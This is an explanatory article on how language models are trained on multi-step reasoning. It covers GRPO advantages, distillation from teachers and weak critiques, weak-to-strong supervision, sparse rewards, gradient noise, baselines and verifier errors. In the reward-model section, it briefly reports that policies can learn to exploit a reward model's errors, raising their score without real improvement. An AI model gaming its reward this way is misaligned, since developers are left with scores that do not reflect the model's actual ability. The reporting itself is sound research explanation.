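# Training signals from weak or noisy critiques for multi-step reasoning in language models

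## How language models are trained on multi-step problems

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the network to predict large amounts of text, which gives it general knowledge and some ability to reason. They then adjust it for particular kinds of work, such as following instructions or solving mathematical problems, in a stage called post-training.

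One way to train a language model on multi-step problems is to collect good solutions and have the model imitate them. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by Kevin Lu of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes the drawback of imitation. The solutions cover only situations that a competent solver reaches, so a model that makes an early mistake lands in a situation that its training examples didn't contain, and its errors compound. The alternative is to let the model attempt problems itself and train it on some signal about those attempts.

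The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over what it writes. A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, sampled from the policy. A verifier is the program or model that decides whether a rollout earns a reward. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer and is usually 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training on outcome rewards from an automatic verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, traces the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1. Most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

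### From four rollouts to one update

A policy might produce four rollouts for the problem 5 + 2 × 3, whose answer is 11. The verifier extracts the last number from each and compares it with an answer key.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus group mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2 × 3 is 6, and 5 + 6 is 11." | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| "5 + 2 is 7, and 7 × 3 is 21." | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| "5 + 2 is 7, and 7 × 3 is 21." | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
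| "2 × 3 is 5, and 5 + 5 is 10." | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The last column holds the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout scored than expected. Its sign sets the direction of the update and its magnitude the strength. "Expected" requires a baseline, and an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped that network. It is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when only the last token of a rollout receives a score. The replacement, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of G rollouts for the same problem and uses their own average as the baseline:

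$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here the mean reward is 1/4. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for the right rollout and 0.0625 for each wrong one, which sum to 0.75. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.433. The right rollout therefore gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. This calculation uses the population form of the standard deviation, which *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out. The sample form, which divides by three instead of four, would give +1.5 and −0.5. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

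The formula gives rare correct rollouts a large advantage. If a share p of the group is right, each right rollout gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1−p)). *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question, so a single right one would get about +7.9 and the 63 wrong ones about −0.13 each. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias with a drawback, since dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. When every rollout in a group gets the same reward (a zero-variance group), all the advantages are zero and the problem provides no training signal for GRPO.

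It remains to turn advantages into changed probabilities. GRPO with outcome rewards gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, write the gradient for one token as

$$g_t = A_t \, \nabla_{z_t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

where π is the policy, y the token it chose, s the text so far, and z the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. A positive advantage raises the probability of the chosen token at the expense of its rivals, and a negative one lowers it.

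A toy calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose that the policy opens with "2" or "5", each with probability 50%, and that training can adjust the two logits directly. In the table, the rollouts that open with "2" have advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, and those that open with "5" both have −0.58. Averaged over the group, the gradient is +0.29 for the logit of "2" and −0.29 for that of "5". A step of size 1 then raises the probability of opening with "2", and so of correctly multiplying first, from 50% to 64%. The fourth rollout also multiplied first but got 2 × 3 wrong, and its negative advantage made the increase smaller. If it had reached 11, the same step size would have raised the probability to 73%. Working out which steps of a rollout caused its success or failure is the problem of credit assignment, and training with an outcome reward relies on averaging over many rollouts to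 solve it.

In real training, the logits depend on billions of shared parameters, so an update made for one problem alters the model's behaviour on others. GRPO also clips the update, so that a token stops contributing once its probability has moved, in the direction of its advantage, by more than a set proportion from its value at sampling. A further penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* used this procedure with about 144,000 questions to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. The scores used in training came from a trained reward model. Later work paired GRPO with exact verifiers.

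### Three signals about one wrong rollout

The verifier returns 0 for the earlier rollout, "5 + 2 is 7, and 7 × 3 is 21." GRPO spreads this reward evenly across the steps, so the correct multiplication, 7 × 3 = 21, gets the same advantage of −0.58 as the premature addition. The one-bit reward doesn't distinguish a mistake in the order of operations from a mistake in arithmetic.

On-policy distillation trains the policy, called the student, to match the probabilities of a second model, the teacher, on text that the student wrote. The teacher assigns a probability to every token, and the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's and the student's probability can serve as that token's advantage. Thinking Machines illustrates this with the same rollout. After "5 +", the teacher gives "2" a probability of only 5% and the following "is" 15%, but it gives both "7" and the final "21" 99%. The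 low probabilities fall where the reasoning went wrong, though "×" in place of "is" could still have rescued it. The wrong answer receives no penalty because it follows almost inevitably from the preceding text.

Thinking Machines compares learning from outcome rewards to learning chess without a coach, where the only feedback is the result of each match, and learning from a teacher model's probabilities to having an instructor grade each move. Reinforcement learning on outcomes provides a roughly fixed number of bits per rollout, regardless of its length, while distillation provides more bits for longer rollouts. The extra information helps only if it is correct. A teacher that also adds before it multiplies would assign high probability to every token of the wrong solution.

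The third signal is a critique, which is written feedback on a rollout. For this rollout, it might be "Check which operation comes first." *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains stronger models on critiques from weaker ones. It argues that the critique writer need not solve the task or find every error, as long as the critique points in a useful direction, such as to a missing condition or an untested boundary case, and does not mislead. Writing such a critique is less demanding than labelling the answer, at least where the policy already has the knowledge to act on the hint.

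A written critique has to be converted into a numerical signal before it can change the model's probabilities. One way to do this is to show the critique to a copy of the policy and use that copy as the teacher. The copy is called a self-teacher because it is the same model as the student, with extra information. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026) describes the more common version, in which the extra information is a verified solution. In both versions, the student receives a number for every token. When the extra information is a critique, the quality of this signal depends on both the critique and how the model interprets it.

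### Weak, noisy and sparse signals

The terms "weak", "noisy" and "sparse" describe different faults in a training signal. A signal is weak if it comes from a source less capable than the model being trained. It is noisy if it is sometimes wrong. For example, a verifier that compares strings may reject "1/2" when the answer key has "0.5", which is a false negative, and a poorly designed verifier may reward a wrong answer, which is a false positive. A signal is sparse if it is rarely informative.

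Weakness, noise and sparsity can each occur without the others. A short program that compares whole numbers with an answer key cannot solve any problems, and is in that sense far weaker than the policy, but it rarely errs if the key is correct. A teacher much stronger than the student can still be noisy, because it may assign a low probability to a correct solution that takes an unfamiliar route. Even a flawless verifier gives a sparser signal as problems get harder. A reward of 1 or 0 carries 1 bit of information when the policy succeeds half the time, 0.81 bits when it succeeds one time in four, and only 0.12 bits when it succeeds one time in 64.

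Sparse rewards and incorrect rewards need different remedies. Sampling more rollouts helps with sparse rewards because each group is then more likely to contain a success. If the answer key is wrong, more rollouts would only teach the wrong answer more reliably, because GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, as Gupta and Joshi point out. The literature uses terms more loosely. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), for instance, counts scarce data, noisy rewards and self-generated rewards all as weak supervision, so its results bear on several faults at once.

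The harm a faulty signal does may also depend on the task. An exact step chain is a task whose answer is right only if every dependent step is right. The sum above has two steps, but a contest algebra problem may have dozens, and a sign dropped early makes the later steps wrong. Errors do occasionally cancel. A rollout that reads "2 × 3 is 5, and 5 + 5 is 11" would earn the full reward, and Gupta and Joshi count such cases as false positives if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning. A checkable constraint is a requirement that one can test on the finished output separately from the others. For example, an instruction might ask for a thank-you letter of under 100 words, without commas, that ends with a postscript. If the letter's only fault is a stray comma, it still meets the other two requirements. A critique writer can find that comma without being able to write a good letter, but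 it may have to follow a long derivation to find the fault in it.

### Supervisors that cannot fully judge the work

Interest in weak training signals comes largely from tasks that, unlike school arithmetic, have no answer key, and where the supervisor is less capable than the model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, established the current experimental setup for studying this problem. Developers commonly steer models by reinforcing the behaviour that human raters prefer, which works when raters can tell good behaviour from bad. But raters could not reliably tell whether a million lines of complicated code written by a model were safe to run or did what the user wanted.

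Models of that kind did not exist to experiment on, so Burns and colleagues let a small model stand in for the human. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Next they trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, as a ceiling. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

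$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is at 60%, the student at 70% and the ceiling at 80%, the student has closed half the gap between supervisor and ceiling and scores 0.5. A student that only matched its supervisor would score 0.

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different margins. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap between their supervisor's performance and their own when trained on correct labels. On chess puzzles, recovery was near zero with the weakest supervisors and above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. It was usually about 10% for predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that a strong pretrained model already represents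 much of what the task requires, so the labels need only elicit it. The students did pick up some of their supervisors' errors, and where the gap in ability was large, accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even against the label, helped in some settings but not all. On the language tasks with the widest gap in size, it raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

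Two features of the design limit what one can infer about multi-step reasoning. First, a weak model's errors depend on the example, which makes them harder to average away than uniform noise. Second, every task required a single judgement or, in chess, a single move, so the student never had to write out a chain of steps and get each one right.

In Anthropic's later *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents recovered 97% of the gap between two small models, compared with 23% for human researchers, but the agents' method brought no significant gain on a production model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on reasoning. A student model that began at 56.7% on a mathematics contest reached 63.1% by learning from the changes reinforcement learning had made to a weaker model. When the student imitated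 the weaker model outright, its score fell to roughly 50%.

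## Sparse rewards and noisy gradients in long chains of reasoning

Training on outcome rewards can fail on a long chain of reasoning for two reasons, which are easy to confuse because the policy stops improving in both cases. The first is a missing signal, where the average update would be close to zero even over unlimited rollouts. The second is noise, where that average would point in a useful direction, but training uses so few rollouts that the actual update is mostly chance. Sampling more rollouts reduces the noise but does much less to fix a missing signal.

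### How success falls with length

Suppose that a policy gets each step of a problem right 90% of the time, that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, and that one wrong step spoils the answer. A problem with N steps then comes out right with probability p = 0.9^N. With G rollouts, the probability of a zero-variance group, in which all succeed or all fail, is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

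| Steps | Success rate | Zero-variance groups (G = 8) | Rollouts needed for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 3% | 7 |
| 20 | 12% | 35% | 24 |
| 40 | 1.5% | 89% | 202 |

In nearly all of these zero-variance groups, every rollout has failed. The chance that all eight rollouts succeed is only 0.02% even for a ten-step problem. Larger groups help, but even with 64 rollouts, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, 39% of groups for a 40-step problem would contain no success.

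The same arithmetic makes small gains in step accuracy valuable. Raising it from 90% to 95% increases the success rate at 40 steps from 1.5% to 13% and cuts the share of zero-variance groups from 89% to 33%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of the length of tasks language models can carry out, highlights this effect. Under these assumptions, a model with 90% step accuracy has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about seven steps, while a model with 99% has the same chance at 69 steps.

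The program samples each rollout in a group separately, so the rollouts are independent, but the steps within a rollout may not be. If accuracy is 90% per step, success on ten steps could be anywhere from 0%, if every rollout contains exactly one error, to 90%, if one rollout in ten gets every step wrong and the rest make no errors. Models can also notice and correct a mistake, which raises success above 0.9^N. For these reasons, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula as only a baseline, though it collects discouraging evidence on recovery. Across 2,518 recorded runs, agents seldom noticed their own mistakes and often left the first one unrepaired. In experiments, inserting errors into a model's history also lowered its accuracy on later steps.

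Models can still carry out very long chains exactly. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a 196-step run of dependent tool calls in which a model executed MD5, an algorithm that scrambles data through a fixed sequence of operations. A model would need 99.65% accuracy at each step to have a 50% chance of finishing such a run without an error. The experimenters made the arithmetic reliable by sampling each basic operation several times and taking the most common result.

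Differences between problems matter at least as much as dependence between steps. If a policy always solved 35% of its training problems and never solved the rest, its average success would match the ten-step row of the table, but every group would have zero variance. Real training sets fall between these two cases. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) ran Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, eight times on each of 37,970 mathematics problems before any training. The model got all eight answers right or all eight wrong on 51.4% of the problems, so training on randomly chosen problems would use about half its computation on rollouts that left the model unchanged.

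### When the expected gradient vanishes

A zero-variance group is an accident of sampling if the policy can sometimes solve the problem, and another eight rollouts might include a success. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, showed that a deeper difficulty remains when one removes the accident. They proved that the expected gradient for a problem x, the average over all possible rollouts, satisfies

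$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

where V is the policy's expected reward on the problem, L the length of the output, γ a measure of how strongly the logits respond to the parameters, and σ the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's outputs. If nearly everything the policy writes earns the same reward, σ is small and so is the gradient. That holds whether the shared reward is good or bad.

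The softmax function, which turns the network's logits into probabilities, gives each output a gradient proportional to its current probability. A perfect solution that the policy almost never generates therefore contributes almost nothing to the gradient. Shifting probability among the outputs that the policy does generate doesn't change the expected reward either, because they all receive the same reward.

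With rewards of 1 and 0, one can read the effect off the gradient directly:

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p(1-p)\,\bigl(\bar S_{\text{right}} - \bar S_{\text{wrong}}\bigr)$$

S is the gradient of a rollout's log-probability, the direction that moves the parameters to make that rollout more likely, and the bars denote averages over right and wrong rollouts. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) derive in *Goldilocks RL* that GRPO's division by the standard deviation replaces p(1−p) with its square root. In the example, going from 10 steps to 40 shrinks p(1−p) from 0.23 to 0.015, a factor of 16, but shrinks its square root only from 0.48 to 0.12, a factor of four. GRPO therefore softens the decline, at least in groups that contain a success.

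The example also shows why imitation doesn't have this problem. Suppose each step has its own logit, which sets the probability of getting that step right. The gradient of the success rate p with respect to each logit is 0.1p, which is 0.035 for 10 steps and 0.0015 for 40. If the policy instead imitates a correct solution, the gradient of the solution's log-probability is 0.1 for every logit, however long the chain is.

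Razin and colleagues built tasks in which they could compute the expected gradient exactly, to rule out the possibility that reinforcement learning merely fails to find good outputs. They took classification problems with few labels and trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example. They then gave each example a single correct label, which for some examples was one the model had not learned to predict. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time but succeeded on the others. Supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward on both groups. In a simplified linear model, the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/σ², while the time supervised training needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/σ.

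On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output all gave lower rewards. A supervised phase beforehand raised the average to 0.54, and a much shorter one, with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the optimization steps, preserved 96% of the reward reached with the full phase. The theorem doesn't depend on the task, but these experiments used small models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on text-generation tasks with graded rewards, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to mathematical reasoning.

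### Why training needs some short problems

A supervised phase can give a policy some successes, but it requires worked solutions. Another way is to include problems that the policy can already solve. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved that such problems are necessary for one task.

The task gives the model a starting point and a list of directed links that form two separate chains of n points each. The model has to name the last point of the chain that contains the start. It writes one point at a time until it reaches the last point of either chain, which ends the rollout. The reward is 1 if that point is on the correct chain and 0 otherwise, regardless of the route. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve every size of this task in a single step, but even a one-layer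 transformer can solve it by following the links one at a time.

The proof covers a one-layer linear transformer that starts with a slight preference for stepping forward along a link rather than backward. If a fixed share c of the training problems start within a fixed distance of the end, training makes every step a forward step with probability at least 1−ε, in time of order n²/(cε²). The skill then extends to starting points at any distance. If every training problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from its end, the policy's behaviour barely changes for a time exponential in n.

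Varied rewards are necessary for learning but not sufficient, as the long problems here show. An untrained policy sometimes jumps between the chains or skips along one, and over a long walk it almost certainly does so at least once. After that, the two end points are equally likely, so about half of all rollouts earn the reward by luck, and fewer than 1% of groups of eight would be zero-variance groups. But the rewarded rollouts took no better steps, on average, than the unrewarded ones, so the difference between the two averages in the gradient formula is close to zero even though p(1−p) is at its maximum. A problem that starts near the end often finishes before any jump occurs, and then a forward step does improve the odds of earning the reward.

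Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the prediction on systems of arithmetic equations, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and a reward for the final answer and its format. They graded problems by the amount of reasoning required and tested on grade 15. Training only on grade 15 plateaued at 52.9% accuracy, while an even mixture of grades 1 to 15 gave 96.2%. A mixture of only grades 1 to 10 still gave 91.6%, but training only on very simple problems was not enough. Short problems remained useful when the researchers held constant the number of different grades, the share of the hardest problems and the training budget, so variety alone doesn't explain the result.

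Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, reached a similar conclusion by experiment. On a graph-search task that the starting model never solved, they tried methods with denser rewards, incentives for diverse attempts and finer credit assignment. None of these got training started, but adding easier examples did, without any change to the algorithm. The denser rewards came from particular published methods, several of which they had to reimplement, so the failure doesn't show that rewards for individual steps can never help with sparsity.

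Both studies used synthetic tasks in which every problem, long or short, can be solved by repeating the same operation. In ordinary mathematics, short problems may require quite different skills from long ones, so it is unclear how much training on short problems would help with long ones.

### Choosing problems by difficulty

If a training set contains problems of varied difficulty, a program can try to select those the policy will learn the most from. For right-or-wrong rewards, both the chance that a group of rollouts contains successes and failures and the factor p(1−p), where p is the policy's success rate on a problem, are greatest when p is one half. The best selection changes as the policy improves, and measuring p for every problem would take many rollouts.

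In Goldilocks RL, a second, smaller language model called the Selector predicts the standard deviation of the policy's rewards on a problem from the problem's text alone. To choose each training problem, the Selector scores eight random candidates. Training uses the candidate with the highest prediction 80% of the time and a random one otherwise, so that the Selector also gets feedback on problems it may have scored too low. The policy attempts the chosen problem 16 times, and the observed standard deviation becomes a new training example for the Selector. Because the Selector needs only the text, it can make predictions for problems the policy has never tried, which is useful for a collection such as OpenMathReasoning, with more than three million entries.

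| Policy | GRPO accuracy | Goldilocks accuracy | Reduction in steps to match GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 16.0% | 20.0% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 44.6% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.0% | 56.7% | 42% |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 40.1% | 44.3% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 52.6% | 49% |

Mahrooghi and colleagues gave both methods eight processors and made Goldilocks reserve one for the Selector, so the comparison accounts for the Selector's compute. They also tried a method that predicts the success rate and aims for a target. It kept the average reward closer to one half than Goldilocks did but produced more zero-variance groups, since an average near one half can come from a mixture of very easy and very hard problems. On Polaris, a set of about 50,000 problems that the policy is given repeatedly, a method that tracks past results for each problem scored 38.9% with the largest policy,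 against 36.0% for Goldilocks. The experiments covered only mathematics with exact verifiers. A Selector that favours problems with varied rewards might also favour those on which a faulty verifier gives inconsistent results.

Koyluoglu's method uses less compute. It sorts problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained policy got right, then keeps a running estimate of how much rewards currently vary in each bin. The estimate for an unused bin grows less certain over time, so the program eventually tries that bin again and can detect when the policy has become able to solve problems it previously could not. With this selection, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 42.9%, compared with 41.6% for random selection. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that generates rollouts first and discards the zero-variance groups, needed 2.1 times as many rollouts to reach the same accuracy. The gain over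 random selection is a modest 1.3 points. The best learning rate and number of problems per update differed between Koyluoglu's method and random selection, so comparing them at a single setting could have favoured either.

The share of training difficulty that comes from groups with no correct rollout is harder to establish. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at successive points in training and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct rollout and relative performance. A weaker model fails more problems by definition, so we can't tell from the correlation whether these groups cause weaker performance or result from it.

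Koyluoglu points out that no selection method can produce a gradient on a problem with p = 0. Such methods can only move computation elsewhere. Other methods construct an update for groups in which every rollout receives the same reward. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a method that derives advantages from the policy's uncertainty at each token. A written critique of a failed rollout can also provide a signal that doesn't depend on comparing rewards.

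### Why longer rollouts give noisier gradients

Once a policy does succeed now and then, the question becomes how accurately a limited number of rollouts reveals the expected gradient. The basic estimate from one rollout is the reward multiplied by a sum with one term per token:

$$\hat g = R \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t, \qquad s_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each s is the direction of parameter change that would make the chosen token more likely. The same reward R multiplies every s, so a success reinforces incidental choices of wording along with the decisive step. The incidental terms cancel over many rollouts, but in a small sample they add noise to the gradient.

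A simple model shows how this grows with length. A policy picks one of two approaches with equal probability. The better approach leads to the right answer 80% of the time and the other 60%. The policy then makes 99 choices of wording that don't affect the answer, each between two equally likely options. Every choice has its own logit, for which s is +0.5 or −0.5. The expected gradient is 0.05 for the logit that governs the approach and zero for the other 99. The variance of the one-rollout estimate is about 0.17 for every logit, or 17.5 in total, while the square of the expected gradient is 0.0025. Averaging over 7,000 rollouts would bring the variance of the whole update down to that square. With 1,000 choices instead of 100, it would take 70,000.

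The linear growth is general. Given the preceding tokens, the expected value of each token's s is zero, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) use this to show that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the gradient variance is at most CH, where H is the number of tokens and C is a limit on the average squared size of s. If the expected gradient doesn't shrink with length, the number of rollouts needed for a given precision may grow in proportion to H. In an exact step chain, the expected gradient does shrink, so the number needed can grow faster.

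Measurements disagree about how closely real models follow this upper bound. *VL Norm* (2025) computed separate gradients for 128 responses and found that their squared distance from the mean rose in proportion to response length. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) estimated the squared size of each token's s and added up the results over each response. Responses of equal length had widely different totals, and longer responses within a group tended to have smaller totals. The policy's confidence probably explains these differences. A token to which the policy gave a probability near 1 has an s near zero, so a long stretch of predictable text adds little noise, while a few uncertain choices can add a lot. The toy model exaggerates the problem because it treats every choice as a coin toss.

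### What a baseline does

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. In the toy model, the average reward is 0.7, and using R − 0.7 in place of R cuts the total variance from 17.5 to 5.2 and the number of rollouts needed from 7,000 to 2,100. Without the baseline, each success pushes the incidental choices by the full reward of 1, and failures do nothing to offset that. With the baseline, a success counts as +0.3 and a failure as −0.7, so failures push the other way.

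The subtraction adds no bias because probabilities sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}[b\,s_t] = b \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Raising the probability of one token lowers that of others, and these effects cancel on average, so subtracting a baseline b does not change the expected gradient if b does not depend on the sampled token. GRPO's baseline, the group's average reward, violates this condition slightly because it includes the rollout's own reward. Before the division by the standard deviation, this only multiplies the expected gradient by (G−1)/G, where G is the group size, without changing its direction. For a group of eight, the factor is 7/8.

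The average reward is a convenient baseline but not always a good one. In the ten-step chain, a correct step has an s of 0.1 and a slip has an s of −0.9, since the policy gave the slip a probability of only 10%. Without a baseline, failed rollouts contribute nothing, so the large terms from slips don't affect the update. Subtracting the average reward of 0.35 includes those terms and makes the variance almost five times as large. The baseline that minimizes the variance for this chain is only 0.04, which is the average reward with each rollout weighted by the squared size of its gradient.

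Li and colleagues adapt this weighted average to individual tokens. Their baseline for position t is

$$B_t = \frac{\mathbb{E}[G_t\,W_t]}{\mathbb{E}[W_t]}, \qquad W_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \|s_j\|^2$$

where G is the reward still to come, which for an outcome reward is just the final reward, and W adds up the squared gradients of the tokens so far. Computing each of those gradients exactly would be far too expensive. The method substitutes a quantity that depends only on probabilities the model has already produced, 1 − 2π(y) + Σπ², where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In the ten-step chain this gives 0.02 for a correct step and 1.62 for a slip.

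The experiments examined a failure in which training proceeds well for hundreds of steps, then the size of the gradient surges and accuracy collapses. The new baseline kept training stable for longer than GRPO's did. It performed as well with groups of four rollouts as with groups of 32, while using 66% fewer tokens on ordinary mathematical reasoning and 68% fewer when the model could also run code. With groups of 16, Qwen3-8B-Base reached a best score of 30.3% on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest using the new baseline, compared with 25.3% using GRPO. These scores are the peaks of each run, which may overstate the performance of methods whose accuracy fluctuates. A baseline that weighted rollouts by length led to early collapse, consistent with the finding that length is a poor predictor of noise.

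PPO's value network, which GRPO dropped, is another source of baselines. It predicts the eventual reward from the text so far, and PPO can also use its later predictions in place of part of the final reward. This reduces noise further, but errors in the predictions may bias the average gradient, and more sampling does not remove that bias. Wei and colleagues compared the two algorithms in more than 1,200 training runs. On mathematics problems with answers of up to 4,096 tokens, the version of PPO that relied most heavily on its predictions did worse than GRPO once batches reached about 1,000 rollouts. For agents that worked at a computer terminal, with up to 65,536 tokens of context, GRPO matched PPO only at about 2,000 rollouts, the largest batch tested, and that comparison rests on a single training run per setting. These results are consistent with the variance argument that longer tasks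 need more rollouts before an unbiased but noisy estimate performs as well as a less noisy, slightly biased one.

### Dividing a fixed number of rollouts

More rollouts per problem give GRPO a more accurate baseline and make zero-variance groups less frequent. With a fixed total, they also leave room for fewer problems. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, calculate the cost. If a batch of B rollouts contains m for each problem, the covariance of the gradient is

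$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_w + \frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_b$$

where Σ_w describes how gradients vary between rollouts for the same problem, and Σ_b how the average gradient varies between problems. The part due to differences between problems grows with m because eight rollouts for one problem share whatever is peculiar to it. If Σ_b were a quarter the size of Σ_w, moving from one rollout per problem to eight would multiply the variance by 2.4.

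Measurements on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model confirmed that, for the same total number of rollouts, eight rollouts per problem gave a higher gradient variance than one. The gap was wider when the training data mixed several subjects. Both conditions used baselines that Choi and colleagues had computed beforehand from eight separate rollouts per problem, which are not included in the total. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the variety of problems, but GRPO couldn't simply switch to one rollout per problem, because it would have no group from which to compute a baseline.

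POISE trains a small linear model to predict the expected reward from the policy's internal activations. It samples two rollouts per problem and computes the baseline for each from the activations of the other, which keeps the baseline independent of the rollout it applies to. Across six kinds of task, POISE outperformed DAPO with eight rollouts per problem at an equal compute budget. A predicted baseline also allows a group of all-wrong rollouts to produce an update. If the prediction is 1.5%, every failure has an advantage of −0.015. The resulting update is tiny, though, and only steers the policy away from the failed attempts.

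### Why a more accurate reward model can teach more slowly

The rewards discussed so far come from an exact check. For the many tasks that have no such check, developers instead train a reward model to score the policy's outputs. They usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of outputs that it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training a policy with a perfectly accurate reward model can still be arbitrarily slow.

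The reason is the same small reward variation that makes the expected gradient vanish. If the true order of three outputs is A, B, C, a reward model that gives them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 ranks every pair correctly, while one that gives them 1, 0 and 0.2 reverses B and C. Output A's advantage, its reward minus the average, is 0.01 under the accurate model and 0.6 under the other, so training with the less accurate model raises the probability of the best output far more quickly. The proof gives a lower limit on training time that scales as the reward variance to the power −1/3. Higher reward variance, meaning a wider spread of rewards across the policy's outputs, therefore speeds up learning, whereas higher gradient variance, meaning more noise in the estimated update, slows it down.

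Razin and colleagues tested the claim by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with several reward models adjusted to a common scale. A high-quality reward model served as the true reward. They also made a copy of it that preserved all its rankings but compressed the rewards into a narrower range. This copy had perfect accuracy and a reward variance of 0.11, but training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. Those models ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own outputs correctly and had reward variances between 0.31 and 0.63. After one pass through the data, the correlation between a model's reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. The correlation between accuracy on the policy's outputs and that gain was −0.28, partly because the compressed model was deliberately included.

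The training algorithm in this test subtracted a baseline but did not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO's division would restore the scale of reward differences that had all shrunk by the same factor across a problem's rollouts, so training with a reward model like the one that scored A, B and C at 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 need not be slow under GRPO. But division can't separate rollouts that received the same reward. An exact verifier, for example, gives every correct rollout the same reward, so GRPO doesn't favor a sound derivation over one that reached the right answer by luck. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limitation with a bonus for correct rollouts whose gradients resemble that of an expert's solution.

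Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may clearly separate one policy's outputs but give nearly equal rewards to another's. In further experiments with publicly available reward models, the model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed from policy to policy. One model had the highest reward variance for every policy and always raised its own reward the most, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match. Even the better models in the Pythia test kept their lead over the true reward only for the first few passes through the data. With longer training, the gains levelled off sooner and could reverse as the policy learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

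## Rewards from a verifier that makes mistakes

Even a program that only compares answers with a key makes mistakes. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, according to Gupta and Joshi. A language model used as the verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

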